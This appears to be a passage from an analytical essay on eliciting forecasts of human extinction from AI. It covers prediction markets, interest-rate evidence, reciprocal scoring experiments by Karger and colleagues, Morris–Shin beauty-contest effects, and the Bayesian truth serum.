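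Nobody could collect on a correct "yes" on either platform, yet Manifold's figure for AI by 2100 is about seven times Metaculus's. The cost of holding "no" would produce a gap in that direction, but so would a difference in who uses the two sites. The wording and dates also don't match exactly, so incentives may not explain the whole gap. Metaculus's own numbers are hard to reconcile too. If AI has a 2% chance of reducing humanity below 5,000 people and extinction from all causes has a 1% chance, then at least half of those AI catastrophes must leave a few survivors. A simpler explanation is that the 76 people who answered one question differ from the 1,800 who answered the other, so a twofold difference can apparently arise without any change in the rewards.

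Manifold users have tried to design markets that avoid the problem. Yudkowsky set up a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030 that is canceled at the start of 2027, with everyone's mana returned. The question text points out that profits and losses still affect traders' wealth until then, so traders can gain by anticipating price movements, though this incentive brings its own distortions. In early 2025 that market stood at 13%, while an ordinary Manifold market on the same event stood at 5%. The ordinary market would be expected to have the lower price if it discouraged "yes" buyers, but people who share Yudkowsky's views may also have been more likely to find his version.

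For another Manifold question, the creator plans to poll experts in 2100 on what probability people in 2023 should have given to extinction or worse from AI before 2075. The market stood at 38% in September 2025, on very little trading. Only survivors can answer the poll, and they are a biased sample. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy to control, with a 1% risk of extinction, or hard to control, with a 90% risk. The right estimate today is about 45%. But in most of the worlds where people survive, AI was easy to control. If survivors report the risk as they have come to understand it, their average answer across those worlds is only about 9%. To avoid this bias, the experts would have to set aside what they had learned since 2023, including the fact that humanity survived.

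### Prices that respond before the end

Other proposals rely on something people would pay for now if they feared extinction. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested trading tickets for places in refuges, shelters built to keep a small group alive through a disaster. A ticket is useful before and during the catastrophe, so its owner doesn't need anyone to settle a bet afterwards. If news makes disaster seem more likely, people should pay more for a ticket.

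Turning the price into a probability is harder. Roughly, a ticket is worth p × s × V, where p is the chance of a catastrophe while the ticket is valid, s is the chance that the refuge would save its occupant, and V is what the buyer would pay to survive. With a 1% chance of catastrophe, a 10% chance of rescue and a V of $5 million, the ticket is worth $5,000. It would be worth the same if catastrophe were ten times as likely and the refuge a tenth as effective. Comparing the prices of tickets for different years would help, because s and V might roughly cancel, leaving the relative risk of the two periods. But if people came to expect a disaster that no refuge could withstand, which is what many fear from AI, ticket prices would fall as the danger grew. Prices would therefore be most informative about disasters that some people could survive in a refuge, which fall short of extinction.

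Interest rates are set in a much larger market. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that if investors expected advanced AI soon, real interest rates would already be high. People who expect to die soon have no reason to save, and people who expect to be far richer would rather borrow against that wealth than save more. In both cases people lend less, so rates rise. Real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so the three concluded that either such AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating it.

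In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is roughly

r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is ordinary impatience, δ is the annual chance of extinction, g is the expected growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. Each percentage point of annual extinction risk adds a point to the interest rate. With γ at 2, each point of growth adds two. The academic version of the argument, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), defines the good outcome as growth above 30% a year, which would send rates to levels that nobody could miss.

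Chow, Halperin and Mazlish present new evidence that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real interest rates. They use inflation-linked bonds from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, and surveys of inflation expectations covering 89 countries. They acknowledge that the simple correlations are only suggestive, because the data points aren't independent. For extinction, they rely on the theory and on earlier research into how the risk of death affects saving.

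The growth half of the argument has critics too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If AI leads to new goods that people badly want, such as cures for ageing, they may value a dollar later more than a dollar today, and so save more. Blockworks reports that the economist Caleb Maresca has published models with opposite results. In one, rates rise as people rush to buy claims on AI's future earnings before their own labour loses its value. In the other, the rate on safe loans falls nearly to zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. In a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, Halperin was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet showing up in interest rates.

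The most direct test so far is *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), which looked at US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields unexpectedly fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

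In Andrews and Farboodi's simple model, the average release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Extreme outcomes include extinction and a world so rich that money stops mattering. The second reading is hard to take literally, because if every release had that effect and it lasted, 30 of them would have removed about three percentage points of annual risk, and investors would have had to start out expecting at least that much. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including a shift of wealth toward rich households that save a lot, and better government finances making Treasury bonds safer. They conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that they can't tell from their data what investors expect it to do.

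They also describe a check for anyone who wants to infer extinction risk from prices. Extinction would make every payment due on a given date worthless, so a change in its probability moves the prices of all such payments by the same proportion. If the ratio between two of these prices changes, something other than extinction risk must have caused it.

An investor who is sure that other investors underrate the risk of extinction can short long-term bonds, which pays off if yields rise. But yields have to rise while there is still time to enjoy the profit, so the investor is betting that other people will become frightened soon enough. Someone who expects the danger to go unrecognised until the last moment has little reason to make the trade, so bond prices may stay wrong.

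Efficient markets would not settle the disagreement in the XPT either. The experts' 3% chance of extinction from AI comes to about 0.04% a year when spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, and the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.005%. If all investors switched from the superforecasters' view to the experts', the formula implies that real interest rates would rise by less than 0.04 percentage points. That is well under half the move that Andrews and Farboodi found at some maturities around an average model release.

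## How reciprocal scoring works and how it was tested

The problem with bets and markets on extinction is that somebody has to settle them after the deadline. Reciprocal scoring instead pays forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers, which organisers can check within days. Because forecasters are paid before anyone knows whether humanity will survive, they no longer have a reason to ignore the outcome in which everyone dies. Showing that the payment also gives them a reason to be right about extinction is harder.

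### The procedure

In the version Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, the organisers first recruit people with strong forecasting records who seem to care about accuracy for its own sake. They divide the recruits into at least two groups. Members can share evidence and argue within their group, but they can't see the other group's answers. Each person predicts the other group's median answer, and the payment shrinks as the squared distance between the prediction and that median grows. The organisers use the median because a few extreme answers barely move it.

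Squared distance, like the Brier score, barely distinguishes between probabilities near zero, so a forecaster who answers 0.38% when the other group's median is 3% loses almost nothing.

### Why hard work should pay

Karger and colleagues explain the incentives with an example in which three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can answer 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick web search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They each win a large prize if all three give the same answer, and nothing otherwise.

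An equilibrium is a set of answers in which nobody can win more by changing only their own answer. This game has three obvious ones: everyone says 0, everyone says 100 million, or everyone says 500 million. Players earn the same reward in all three, but some take less work.

Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy equilibria by adding some assumptions. Anna always works hard and answers in good faith, and the others know that someone like her is taking part, even if they don't know who. The prize is large enough to be worth the effort. Everyone expects anyone who works hard to reach the same answer. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing the modelling and saying 500 million as well.

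The argument has a gap, though. If Anna works and Charlie says 0, Bob can't win, because all three answers have to match, so he may as well skip the work. It is therefore also an equilibrium for Anna to work while Bob and Charlie both say 0. Bob and Charlie have good reason to avoid this outcome, since nobody gets paid, but to do so they have to trust each other as well as Anna.

Anna's influence also disappears once the organisers pay people for matching a median. If she belongs to a group of twelve and the other eleven say 0, the group's median is 0, and the opposing group does best by saying 0 too. For the scoring to work in practice, forecasters have to believe that most of the other group is working hard. That is plausible if the other group consists of people who have done well in past tournaments. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that the forecasters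 have to be good, know that the others are good, and know that the others know it.

The assumption that hard work leads everyone to the same answer is the most doubtful one when the subject is extinction. After four months of work in the XPT, the superforecasters' and experts' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI still differed by a factor of about eight. Forecasters who know about this disagreement can't assume that careful research will lead the other group to the same answer as theirs.

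Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. A forecaster who puts in effort e gets an estimate of the true value θ, with random error that has a variance of 1/e, and then reports f. The forecaster wants to keep the following total as small as possible:

α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)² + C(e)

Here f̄ is the average of everyone's reports, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the size of the prize, and C(e) is the cost of the effort. The best report is

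f = (α × best guess of the truth + π × best guess of the others' average) / (α + π)

If everyone's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, a forecaster's best guess of the others' average is the same as their best guess of the truth, so they report what they believe. A bigger prize also leads forecasters to put in more effort. For example, if each unit of effort costs c, the forecaster chooses e = √((α + π)/c), so quadrupling α + π doubles the effort.

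Two features of the model matter a great deal for extinction questions. If α is zero, any number that everyone expects everyone else to report is an equilibrium, so the honest result depends on a motive other than the prize. The model also assumes that forecasters' errors are independent. If they all read the same flawed argument and err in the same direction, they will agree and collect their prizes, and the payments won't reveal the mistake.

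### Four ways to win without being right

Karger and colleagues list four ways in which forecasters might depart from honest, careful answers, and they propose remedies for each.

A forecaster may expect the other group to be biased. Suppose Bob believes that pandemics will kill 500 million people but expects the other group to say 100 million. If he cares equally about the truth and the prize, the formula gives a best report of 300 million. The proposed remedy is to recruit people whose records give no reason to expect a bias, such as superforecasters, whose probabilities proved well calibrated on elections, economic output and other subjects. In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues add that forecasters must not be able to guess the other group's prior opinions. If Bob knows that he is predicting a panel of China hawks, he can imitate their views without doing any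 research. Both safeguards are weaker for extinction, because nobody has a record of accurate extinction forecasts and a forecaster who knows who is in a group can often guess which way it leans on AI.

Forecasters may also leave out information that they think the others lack. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, illustrates this with a simpler game in which two people win if they give a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should still write "lynx", because the other player probably will. Karger and colleagues imagine a forecaster who has read a useful article in a language that few others know. They propose using large groups that share information freely. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. The forecaster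 should therefore assume that the other group knows about it.

That reassuring figure depends on the assumed size of the other group and each member's chance of finding the article. With twelve people in the group, the chance that they all miss it is 28%. With 50 people who each have a 1% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is about 60%. Whoever finds the article must also persuade enough teammates to move the median. The remedy should work for facts that a diligent searcher would find, but much less well for a specialist's unpublished knowledge.

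The third worry is laziness. To counter it, Karger and colleagues suggest choosing people who value their reputation for rigour, requiring everyone to contribute visibly to the group's discussion, and holding a contest within each group for the best written reasons, with outside judges. They have some indirect evidence that paying people by reciprocal scoring also helps. In an online experiment that used none of these safeguards, people paid this way spent a median of 44 minutes on the forecasts, compared with 41 minutes for people offered a prize for accuracy and 37 for people with no reward for accuracy.

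Finally, two friends in different groups could agree on a number. The proposed defences are anonymous membership, monitoring of the discussions, and more than two groups, so that a forecaster doesn't know whose answers will count. *Mantic Monday 11/15* doubts that this would stop a dedicated cheater but points out that people can cheat in most tournaments. Lehmann says no scheme of this kind can rule out collusion, and describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which some players were paid to match each other. They quickly settled on false reports that paid better than true ones, while players on a fixed wage were more honest. The game made this easy, because people played many rounds, had only two possible answers and could see the payoffs. An anonymous tournament with one round of payments is much harder to rig, although people can also converge without contact if they all know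 of the same prominent number.

### The test against real outcomes

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would resolve within a month. They recruited forecasters through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. After excluding people who failed attention checks, rushed through the survey or gave logically impossible answers, they had 1,284 forecasters.

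Each person predicted ten quantities for 30 June, including new Covid-19 deaths in India, the price of oil, the high temperature in New York and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each quantity, they gave the five values that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. Everyone received $5, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions, each with a different way of winning a $100 bonus. A separate panel of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions.

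| Condition | People | Who won the bonus | Median error, middle figure only | Median error, all five figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 433 | Five people drawn at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | The five closest to the outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | The five closest to the superforecaster panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecaster panel | 17 | The five closest to the outcomes | −0.87 | −0.82 |

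The errors are squared distances from the outcome, rescaled so that the control group's mean is zero and its standard deviation is one. Lower is better. (The control group's median is below zero because a few terrible forecasts pull its mean up.)

Karger and colleagues had chosen the middle figure in advance as their main measure. On that measure, people under reciprocal scoring did about as well as people under Brier scoring (p = 0.40) and clearly better than the controls (p = 0.001). An earlier pilot with different questions also found no significant difference between the two scoring methods, but it was too small to provide much evidence.

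Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring on all five figures together (p = 0.03). This may reflect the measure more than the forecasts. Karger and colleagues added up the squared distances between each of the five figures and the outcome, which penalizes people for admitting uncertainty. In their own example, a forecaster gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees, and the temperature turns out to be 75, for a total of 1,125. Someone who wrote 80 five times would have scored 125, despite expressing complete certainty in a wrong number.

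The researchers told people in the Brier condition that a narrower range would score better if it was close to the outcome, while people in the reciprocal condition had to match the panel's range. The median ranges in the Brier condition were narrower on eight of the ten questions and equally wide on the other two. Reciprocal scoring's small disadvantage could therefore come from people in that condition giving more honest ranges.

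The similar results on the main measure don't prove that the two methods are equally good. Going by the reported standard errors, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of about 0.14, most of the 0.19 by which the Brier group beat the controls. The bonuses were also small. With five prizes for more than 400 people in a condition, the average person could expect little more than $1. Lehmann points out that paying only the top performers can reward gambling over honesty, though this affected both scoring methods.

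The control group received different instructions from the other groups, as well as a different way to win the money. The researchers asked the controls to answer as they would if talking with friends, and told them that nobody would contact them about their accuracy. They told the reciprocal group that superforecasters are very accurate, so the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. According to Lehmann, several experiments have found that people answer more truthfully when researchers assure them that honesty pays, even without explaining the scoring scheme. Some of the reciprocal group's improvement over the controls may therefore come from being told that accuracy pays. The comparison with Brier scoring is fairer, because people in that condition heard a similar message.

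It's also unclear how much participants in the reciprocal condition were predicting the panel's answers. If they were, their answers should have been closer to the panel's than those of people in the Brier condition, who were simply trying to be accurate. But on seven of the ten questions, the Brier group's median was closer. For new Covid-19 cases in India, for example, the panel's median was about 75,000, the Brier group's 118,000 and the reciprocal group's 122,000. Most participants probably had no idea what a superforecaster would say about Indian case counts or earthquakes, so they gave their own best guess. Karger and colleagues want the method to work this way, but it makes the experiment an easy test, because reciprocal scoring can go wrong only when people expect others to give answers that differ from what they themselves believe.

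### Two teams predicting each other

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues tested two teams that predicted each other, an arrangement that the later experiment with the superforecaster panel didn't use. Each team had about a dozen people who had excelled in earlier tournaments. The teams estimated how many Americans Covid-19 would kill in 2020 and 2021, and how many it would kill if the government immediately adopted each of eleven policies or two packages of policies. They had two weeks, including four days in which they worked alone.

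The teams ranked the policies in much the same order by how many lives each would save in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 means an identical order. Together they favoured a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they expected to prevent more than 40,000 deaths that year.

Nobody can check those estimates directly, because the government didn't adopt the policies at the time. Karger and colleagues compared them with later research, with mixed results. The teams expected little from a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, and a study of European regions also found restrictions on large gatherings among the least effective measures. But the teams rated the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. The policies that researchers studied were often looser than the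 one in the tournament, so different definitions may explain part of the conflict. *Mantic Monday 11/15* adds that even a close match with the research wouldn't be very impressive, because the forecasters might all have found the same good paper and reported its results.

The teams agreed about which policies were best, but their forecasts of total deaths, which could be checked against what happened, were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000, and the median forecaster gave deaths only a 5% chance of exceeding 300,000. The US had reported almost 317,000 deaths that year by the end of September. Other forecasters had made similar projections for 2020, so the scoring method wasn't obviously to blame.

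Afterwards, 19 participants completed an anonymous survey. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. The most common reason, mentioned seven times, was that their own team's median seemed a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Four thought the other team might be biased, and three thought they knew something the other team didn't.

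The problems that Karger and colleagues foresaw did occur among skilled forecasters, but on a small scale. Lowering a 3% forecast by 15% would give about 2.6%, still far above 0.38%. People might adjust their answers more on extinction, where they have less data and a stronger sense of what the other side thinks.

### What kept the panel honest

In the 2021 experiment, the superforecasters on the panel could win a prize for accurate forecasts of outcomes only weeks away, which gave them a reason to find out the truth. The other participants had a reason to work out what the panel thought, so their reward depended indirectly on the truth. A panel forecasting extinction can't be rewarded for accuracy in this way. If organisers pay two groups for predicting each other, neither group earns anything for being right about extinction itself.

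In a related criticism of the experiment, Lehmann says participants may have thought that the panel's forecasts were much closer to the truth than their own, which would have given them a stronger incentive to be accurate than predicting the forecasts of people no better than themselves. Lehmann considers the design closer to proxy scoring, which uses a combination of other people's forecasts as a temporary stand-in for the outcome. In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017), Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues tested that method on data from a large geopolitical tournament and found it competitive with ordinary proper scoring when there were few questions.

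The experiment's instructions slightly weaken the objection about the missing anchor. As printed in the appendix by Karger and colleagues, they told people in the reciprocal condition that the superforecasters' own scores would depend on matching one another. (Lehmann writes that participants heard nothing about how the panel was scored, but the instructions include this statement.) Participants therefore did about as well as the Brier group while believing that the panel's scores did not depend directly on the outcomes. But they had also heard that the superforecasters were famously accurate. That reputation came from questions with known answers, and no organiser could honestly give the same assurance about extinction.

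In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues acknowledged that reciprocal scoring offers "only intersubjective truth" and that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. They proposed pairing every long-run question that has a real answer with a question about what the other team will say, and asking similar pairs about early warning signs that resolve within a year or so. Researchers could then see whether people who predict other forecasters well also predict events well, and how quickly that connection weakens as the events get further away. They expected predictions of other forecasters' answers to lose accuracy more slowly over long periods than direct predictions of events, but wrote that nobody yet knew how fast the connection would weaken. Success on near-term signs would also not show whether the same people can judge an event that has never happened.

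Lehmann's review covers more than 25 methods of eliciting beliefs that nobody can check, but the 2020 and 2021 studies are the only tests of reciprocal scoring it discusses. Newer experiments on similar methods are mostly encouraging. Lehmann reports that in 2025 Atanasov and colleagues tested proxy scoring on unlikely events and found that, compared with no incentive, it improved accuracy as much as Brier scoring did. Like extinction, these events have small probabilities, so they are a closer comparison than oil prices. But researchers can only measure accuracy on questions with known answers, so no experiment can directly test how well people forecast extinction under any payment scheme.

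Another 2025 experiment in Lehmann's review, by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, measured effort. Participants had to work out which of two boxes the researchers had chosen, and they could do extra unpaid tasks for clues. People who bet on the correct answer did the most extra tasks. People who bet on one another's answers did fewer, but more than people on a fixed payment. Paying for agreement therefore produced some of the extra effort that paying for correct answers did.

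The choice of the median may be a weakness too. Hege and Kutyniok (2026), in *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes*, scored AI language models' forecasts against the combined forecasts of other models. These scores closely tracked the models' Brier scores once the questions resolved, but only with a suitable way of combining forecasts. Simple means and medians could do poorly, while averaging the log-odds and then pushing the result further from 50% worked consistently well. This is evidence about how to measure accuracy, not about how people would behave if their pay depended on the scores. Lehmann raises the same objection to studies that apply new scoring methods to old forecasts, since people might have answered differently under different incentives.

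Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too thin to recommend any of these methods yet, and argues that researchers should compare them with simply asking people what they think, which usually works fairly well. Asking is also the realistic alternative for extinction questions, where Brier scoring isn't available. The best evidence that reciprocal scoring does better is its 0.18 advantage over the control group in the 2021 experiment, on questions that resolved within a month.

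## Whether predicting other forecasters pulls answers toward a shared figure

In *The General Theory* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A reader who wants to win has to predict which faces the others will pick, while the others are trying to do the same. Those may not be the faces the reader likes best, or even the ones they think most people like best. A film star's face would be a good choice even for a reader who finds it plain, because everyone would recognise it and expect others to.

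Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for matching another group's median. If they expect that group to answer near a well-known estimate of extinction risk, they could report a similar figure even when they believe a different one.

### How a public figure changes the best answer

In the model of reciprocal scoring that Karger and colleagues use, forecasters do best by reporting their own estimate. This result depends on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that forecasters consider every possible value equally likely before doing any research. They therefore have no common starting point when they predict others' answers.

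Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analysed a similar game in which people do have one. Each player sees a public figure, y, which everyone knows that everyone has seen, and a private estimate, x. Players want to be close to the truth and also close to the average answer. If r is the share of the weight that falls on matching others, the best report is

f = (1 − r) × best guess of the truth + r × best guess of the others' average

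This is the formula from Karger and colleagues' model, with r equal to π/(α + π), where π is the size of the prize and α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth. Let a be the precision (one divided by the variance of the error) of the public figure and b that of the private estimate. An honest forecaster gives the private estimate a weight of b/(a + b).

Now suppose everyone else gives their private estimates a weight of K. Those estimates should scatter around the truth, so a forecaster expects the others' average to be K times the truth plus (1 − K) times y. Putting that into the formula for the best report gives the forecaster's own private estimate a weight of b(1 − r + rK)/(a + b). In equilibrium everyone uses the same weight, so this must equal K, and

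K = b(1 − r) / (a + b(1 − r))

If there is no public figure, a is zero and K is 1, which is Karger and colleagues' result. If there is one, K is smaller than the honest weight whenever r is above zero.

Guesses about other forecasters' guesses move toward the public figure because everyone knows it. If a forecaster's private estimate and the public figure are equally precise, their best guess of the truth gives each a weight of one half. Their guess of what others think on average gives the private estimate a quarter, their guess of what others think others think gives it an eighth, and so on, with the rest going to the public figure.

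Applying these weights to log-odds makes sense for small probabilities, because moving from 0.1% to 1% then counts about as much as moving from 1% to 10%. The table shows this calculation for two equally precise sources.

| Weight on matching others (r) | Public figure 0.1%, private estimate 10% | Public figure 10%, private estimate 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (honest answer) | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.48% | 2.3% |
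| 0.8 | 0.22% | 4.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.13% | 8.2% |

An r of 0.8 means that the prize matters four times as much as the truth. In the middle column the reward then cuts the answer to about a fifth of the honest one, and in the last column it raises it nearly fivefold. Being paid to predict others therefore has no built-in tendency to make extinction look unlikely. It lowers forecasts where the well-known figure is low and raises them where that figure is high. (The exact numbers assume that the prize depends on distance in log-odds. Karger and colleagues proposed squared distance in the answers themselves, which would change the sizes but not the direction.)

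The reward harms a group's published figure more than it harms any one forecast. Private errors tend to cancel out when many answers are combined, but everyone's answer shares any error in the public figure, so that error doesn't cancel. Morris and Shin show that someone who wants the average of n answers to be accurate would like each person to give their private estimate a weight of nb/(a + nb). For twelve people and equally precise sources, that is 92%. Honest forecasters would use 50%, and forecasters with an r of 0.8 would use 17%. The expected squared error of the group's average would be about 2.6 times as large with the reward as with honest answers. This assumes that private errors are independent, which is unlikely if the forecasters have read the same few books about AI.

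A public figure also undermines the claim that bigger prizes buy more effort. Morris and Shin point out that people who expect to underuse private information have less reason to pay for it. If a public figure of precision a is added to Karger and colleagues' effort model, with c as the cost of each unit of effort, the equilibrium effort becomes

e = √((α + π)/c) − a(α + π)/α

The second term is new, and it grows faster than the first. With α = 1, a = 1 and c = 0.01, effort rises from 9 units with no prize to 25 with a prize of 24, then falls to zero at a prize of 99. Past a certain point, raising the prize encourages forecasters to look up the well-known number.

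### How strong the pull is in the laboratory

People do behave this way, though not exactly as the theory predicts. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015), in *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests*, ran the Morris–Shin game with 108 people in Lyon, mostly students, in groups of six. Each player saw a public hint and a private hint about a hidden number, gave a best estimate of the number, and then gave a second answer that earned more the closer it was to both the number and the other players' answers.

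When the public and private hints were equally accurate, people gave the public hint a weight of 0.51 in their best estimates, almost exactly the correct 0.5. In the matching game, they gave it 0.75 when r was 0.85, below the theoretical 0.87, and 0.66 when r was 0.5, close to the theoretical 0.67. In the example with a public figure of 0.1% and a private estimate of 10%, a weight of 0.75 produces an answer of 0.32%, while the theoretical weight of 0.87 produces 0.18%.

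The rounds most relevant to extinction gave players a public hint with twice the private hint's range of error. A careful player estimating the number would have given the public hint a weight of about 0.10, but people gave it 0.36. In the matching game with r at 0.85, they gave it 0.61, compared with a theoretical weight of 0.41. People rely too heavily on poor public information even when they aren't rewarded for agreeing, and every public estimate of extinction risk from AI is poor information by the standards of this experiment. Players learned the hidden number after each round, so they could find out how bad the public hint was, but extinction forecasters can't check public estimates this way.

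### Which figure, and whose

When the XPT began in June 2022, forecasters could have converged on any of several public figures. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 1 in 10, though that category includes outcomes other than extinction. Metaculus's figure for near-extinction from AI by 2100 was 1.56%. Someone who preferred a base rate could note that humans have survived for about 3,000 centuries, which suggests a risk of 0.03% or less per century before allowing for new technology.

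It's harder to say which of these most influenced each group. Ord's figure was probably more familiar to the experts than to the superforecasters, since many more of the experts had been to effective altruism meetups. The model depends on whether people expect others in their group to know the figure, and an expert could reasonably expect that of other experts. Superforecasters tend to start from base rates and to know that other superforecasters do the same, which may have given them a different and much lower shared starting point.

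Once a team starts talking, its own running median may influence members' forecasts more than any published number, as it did for some forecasters in the 2020 Covid-19 tournament.

The effect on the gap between superforecasters and experts depends on whom each forecaster has to predict. If they predict only members of their own group, each group can settle on its own familiar figure. Disagreement within each group then shrinks, but the gap between the groups stays, or widens if those figures are further apart than the groups' beliefs.

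If each group predicts the other, and both know roughly what the other believes, the reward pulls them together. Each side's best report, in log-odds, is then

(own belief + r × other side's belief) / (1 + r)

Suppose the superforecasters believe 0.38% and the AI experts believe 3%, as in the XPT. With r at 0.8, the superforecasters would report about 0.96% and the experts about 1.2%. The eightfold disagreement would almost vanish from the published numbers, although nobody had changed their mind. An organiser who saw only the paid answers might conclude that the two groups had persuaded each other.

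A forecaster who doesn't know which of the two groups they are predicting has to hedge between them. Hiding who is in each group, which Karger and colleagues recommend as a defence against cheating, would therefore also move everyone's answers toward the middle.

### What weakens the pull

The case for reciprocal scoring depends on peers being capable, information flowing freely and forecasters caring about the truth for its own sake. The Morris–Shin formula includes each of these conditions, so we can use it to see how much each one helps.

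Capable peers have precise private estimates, so b is large. Suppose b is nine times a. In the example with a public figure of 0.1% and a private estimate of 10%, the honest answer rises to 6.5%, and the rewarded answer with r at 0.8 is 2.0%. The reward still cuts the answer by a factor of three, compared with nearly five when the two sources were equally precise. Caring about the truth lowers r, which shrinks this gap more. With equally precise sources and r at 0.2, the rewarded answer is 0.81%, close to the honest 1.0%.

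Free discussion works by turning private information into common knowledge, but only for arguments that both groups find separately. If they find every relevant argument, no forecaster has private information left to suppress, and the shared figure already reflects those arguments.

Psychologists have found that people overestimate how many others share their opinions. This false-consensus effect may also help, because, as Lehmann notes, people who assume theirs is the majority view will report it honestly even when the reward is for agreement. Superforecasters and AI experts who have spent months arguing with each other are unlikely to make that assumption.

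Organisers can check some of this. They can measure forecasters' skill on questions that resolve within a year or two, although a good record on those questions is only weak evidence that anyone's estimate of extinction risk is precise. They can read the discussions to see whether both groups found the same arguments. For a stricter test, they could give one member of one group a relevant but obscure fact and see whether it affected that group's answers.

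Concern for the truth, α, is harder to observe, and Karger and colleagues treat it as unobserved in their model, but its effects can be tested. Organisers could vary the prize at random and see whether larger prizes bring answers closer to the well-known figures. They could also ask each person what they believe, without payment, and compare that with the paid prediction. Nobody can check how precise the public figure is, though the formula depends on that precision as much as on anything else.

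In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues call measures of this kind "silver-standard" and say that organisers should trust them only with statistical evidence that they work. That evidence could be that the measures reduce random variation in estimates, reduce systematic variation, or predict objective indicators. Low random variation is an unreliable sign of quality when forecasters are pulled toward a shared figure, because forecasters who all copy the same number show very little of it. They would also show little systematic variation if both groups copied that number. Only the third criterion, predicting objective indicators, can distinguish a well-founded consensus from one produced by copying.

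### Rewarding views that others underestimate

Several researchers have tried to design payments that make it worthwhile to report an unpopular view even when nobody knows the right answer. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Respondents choose an answer from a list and also predict what share of the group will choose each one. The payment for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio between its actual share and the geometric mean of the shares everyone predicted for it. An answer therefore earns money if it is "surprisingly common", meaning more popular than the group expected. Respondents also earn more if their predictions are accurate.

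Suppose 100 forecasters say whether the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is above 1%. Thirty say yes and expect 35% of the group to say yes. The other 70 say no and expect 20% of the group to say yes.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Payment for the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 1% | 30% | 23.7% | +0.24 |
| 1% or below | 70% | 75.2% | −0.07 |

The minority wins, and its members could have expected this. Someone who finds an argument convincing has reason to think others will too, so people who hold a view usually estimate its popularity higher than people who reject it do. They therefore expect the group as a whole to underestimate that popularity. Under reciprocal scoring, the same 30 people would have had a reason to move their answers toward the majority's.

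The truth serum needs a large group, and it assumes that everyone began with the same beliefs and would draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. Lehmann says that respondents in published datasets often start with very different beliefs. The XPT also casts doubt on these assumptions. Robert Aumann's theorem and later extensions of it show that rational people who start from the same beliefs and keep telling each other their current estimates must eventually agree. Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion in the XPT barely moved either side. Either the participants started from different beliefs or they didn't update as the theory requires, and the truth serum depends on both assumptions.

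Another weakness is that the method needs a list of answers, so a forecaster's probability has to go into one of a few ranges. Lehmann describes a study by Zhou and colleagues that applied the method to long-term energy prices. Predictions of an 11% to 25% increase would have earned a high score, as would predictions of more than 50%, but predictions in between would have earned a negative score, a pattern that no sensible measure of accuracy could produce. Scores for ranges such as 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10% could easily show the same pattern in a panel of 30 AI specialists.

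Still, organisers could use the truth serum for extinction straight away, because the payments depend only on answers they already have. There is a little evidence that the payments themselves make people more honest. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones, and saw their truth-serum score after every answer. Nobody told them that honest answers would score better, but they claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey went on. However, recognising a name takes no research, and the participants had many rounds to learn from.

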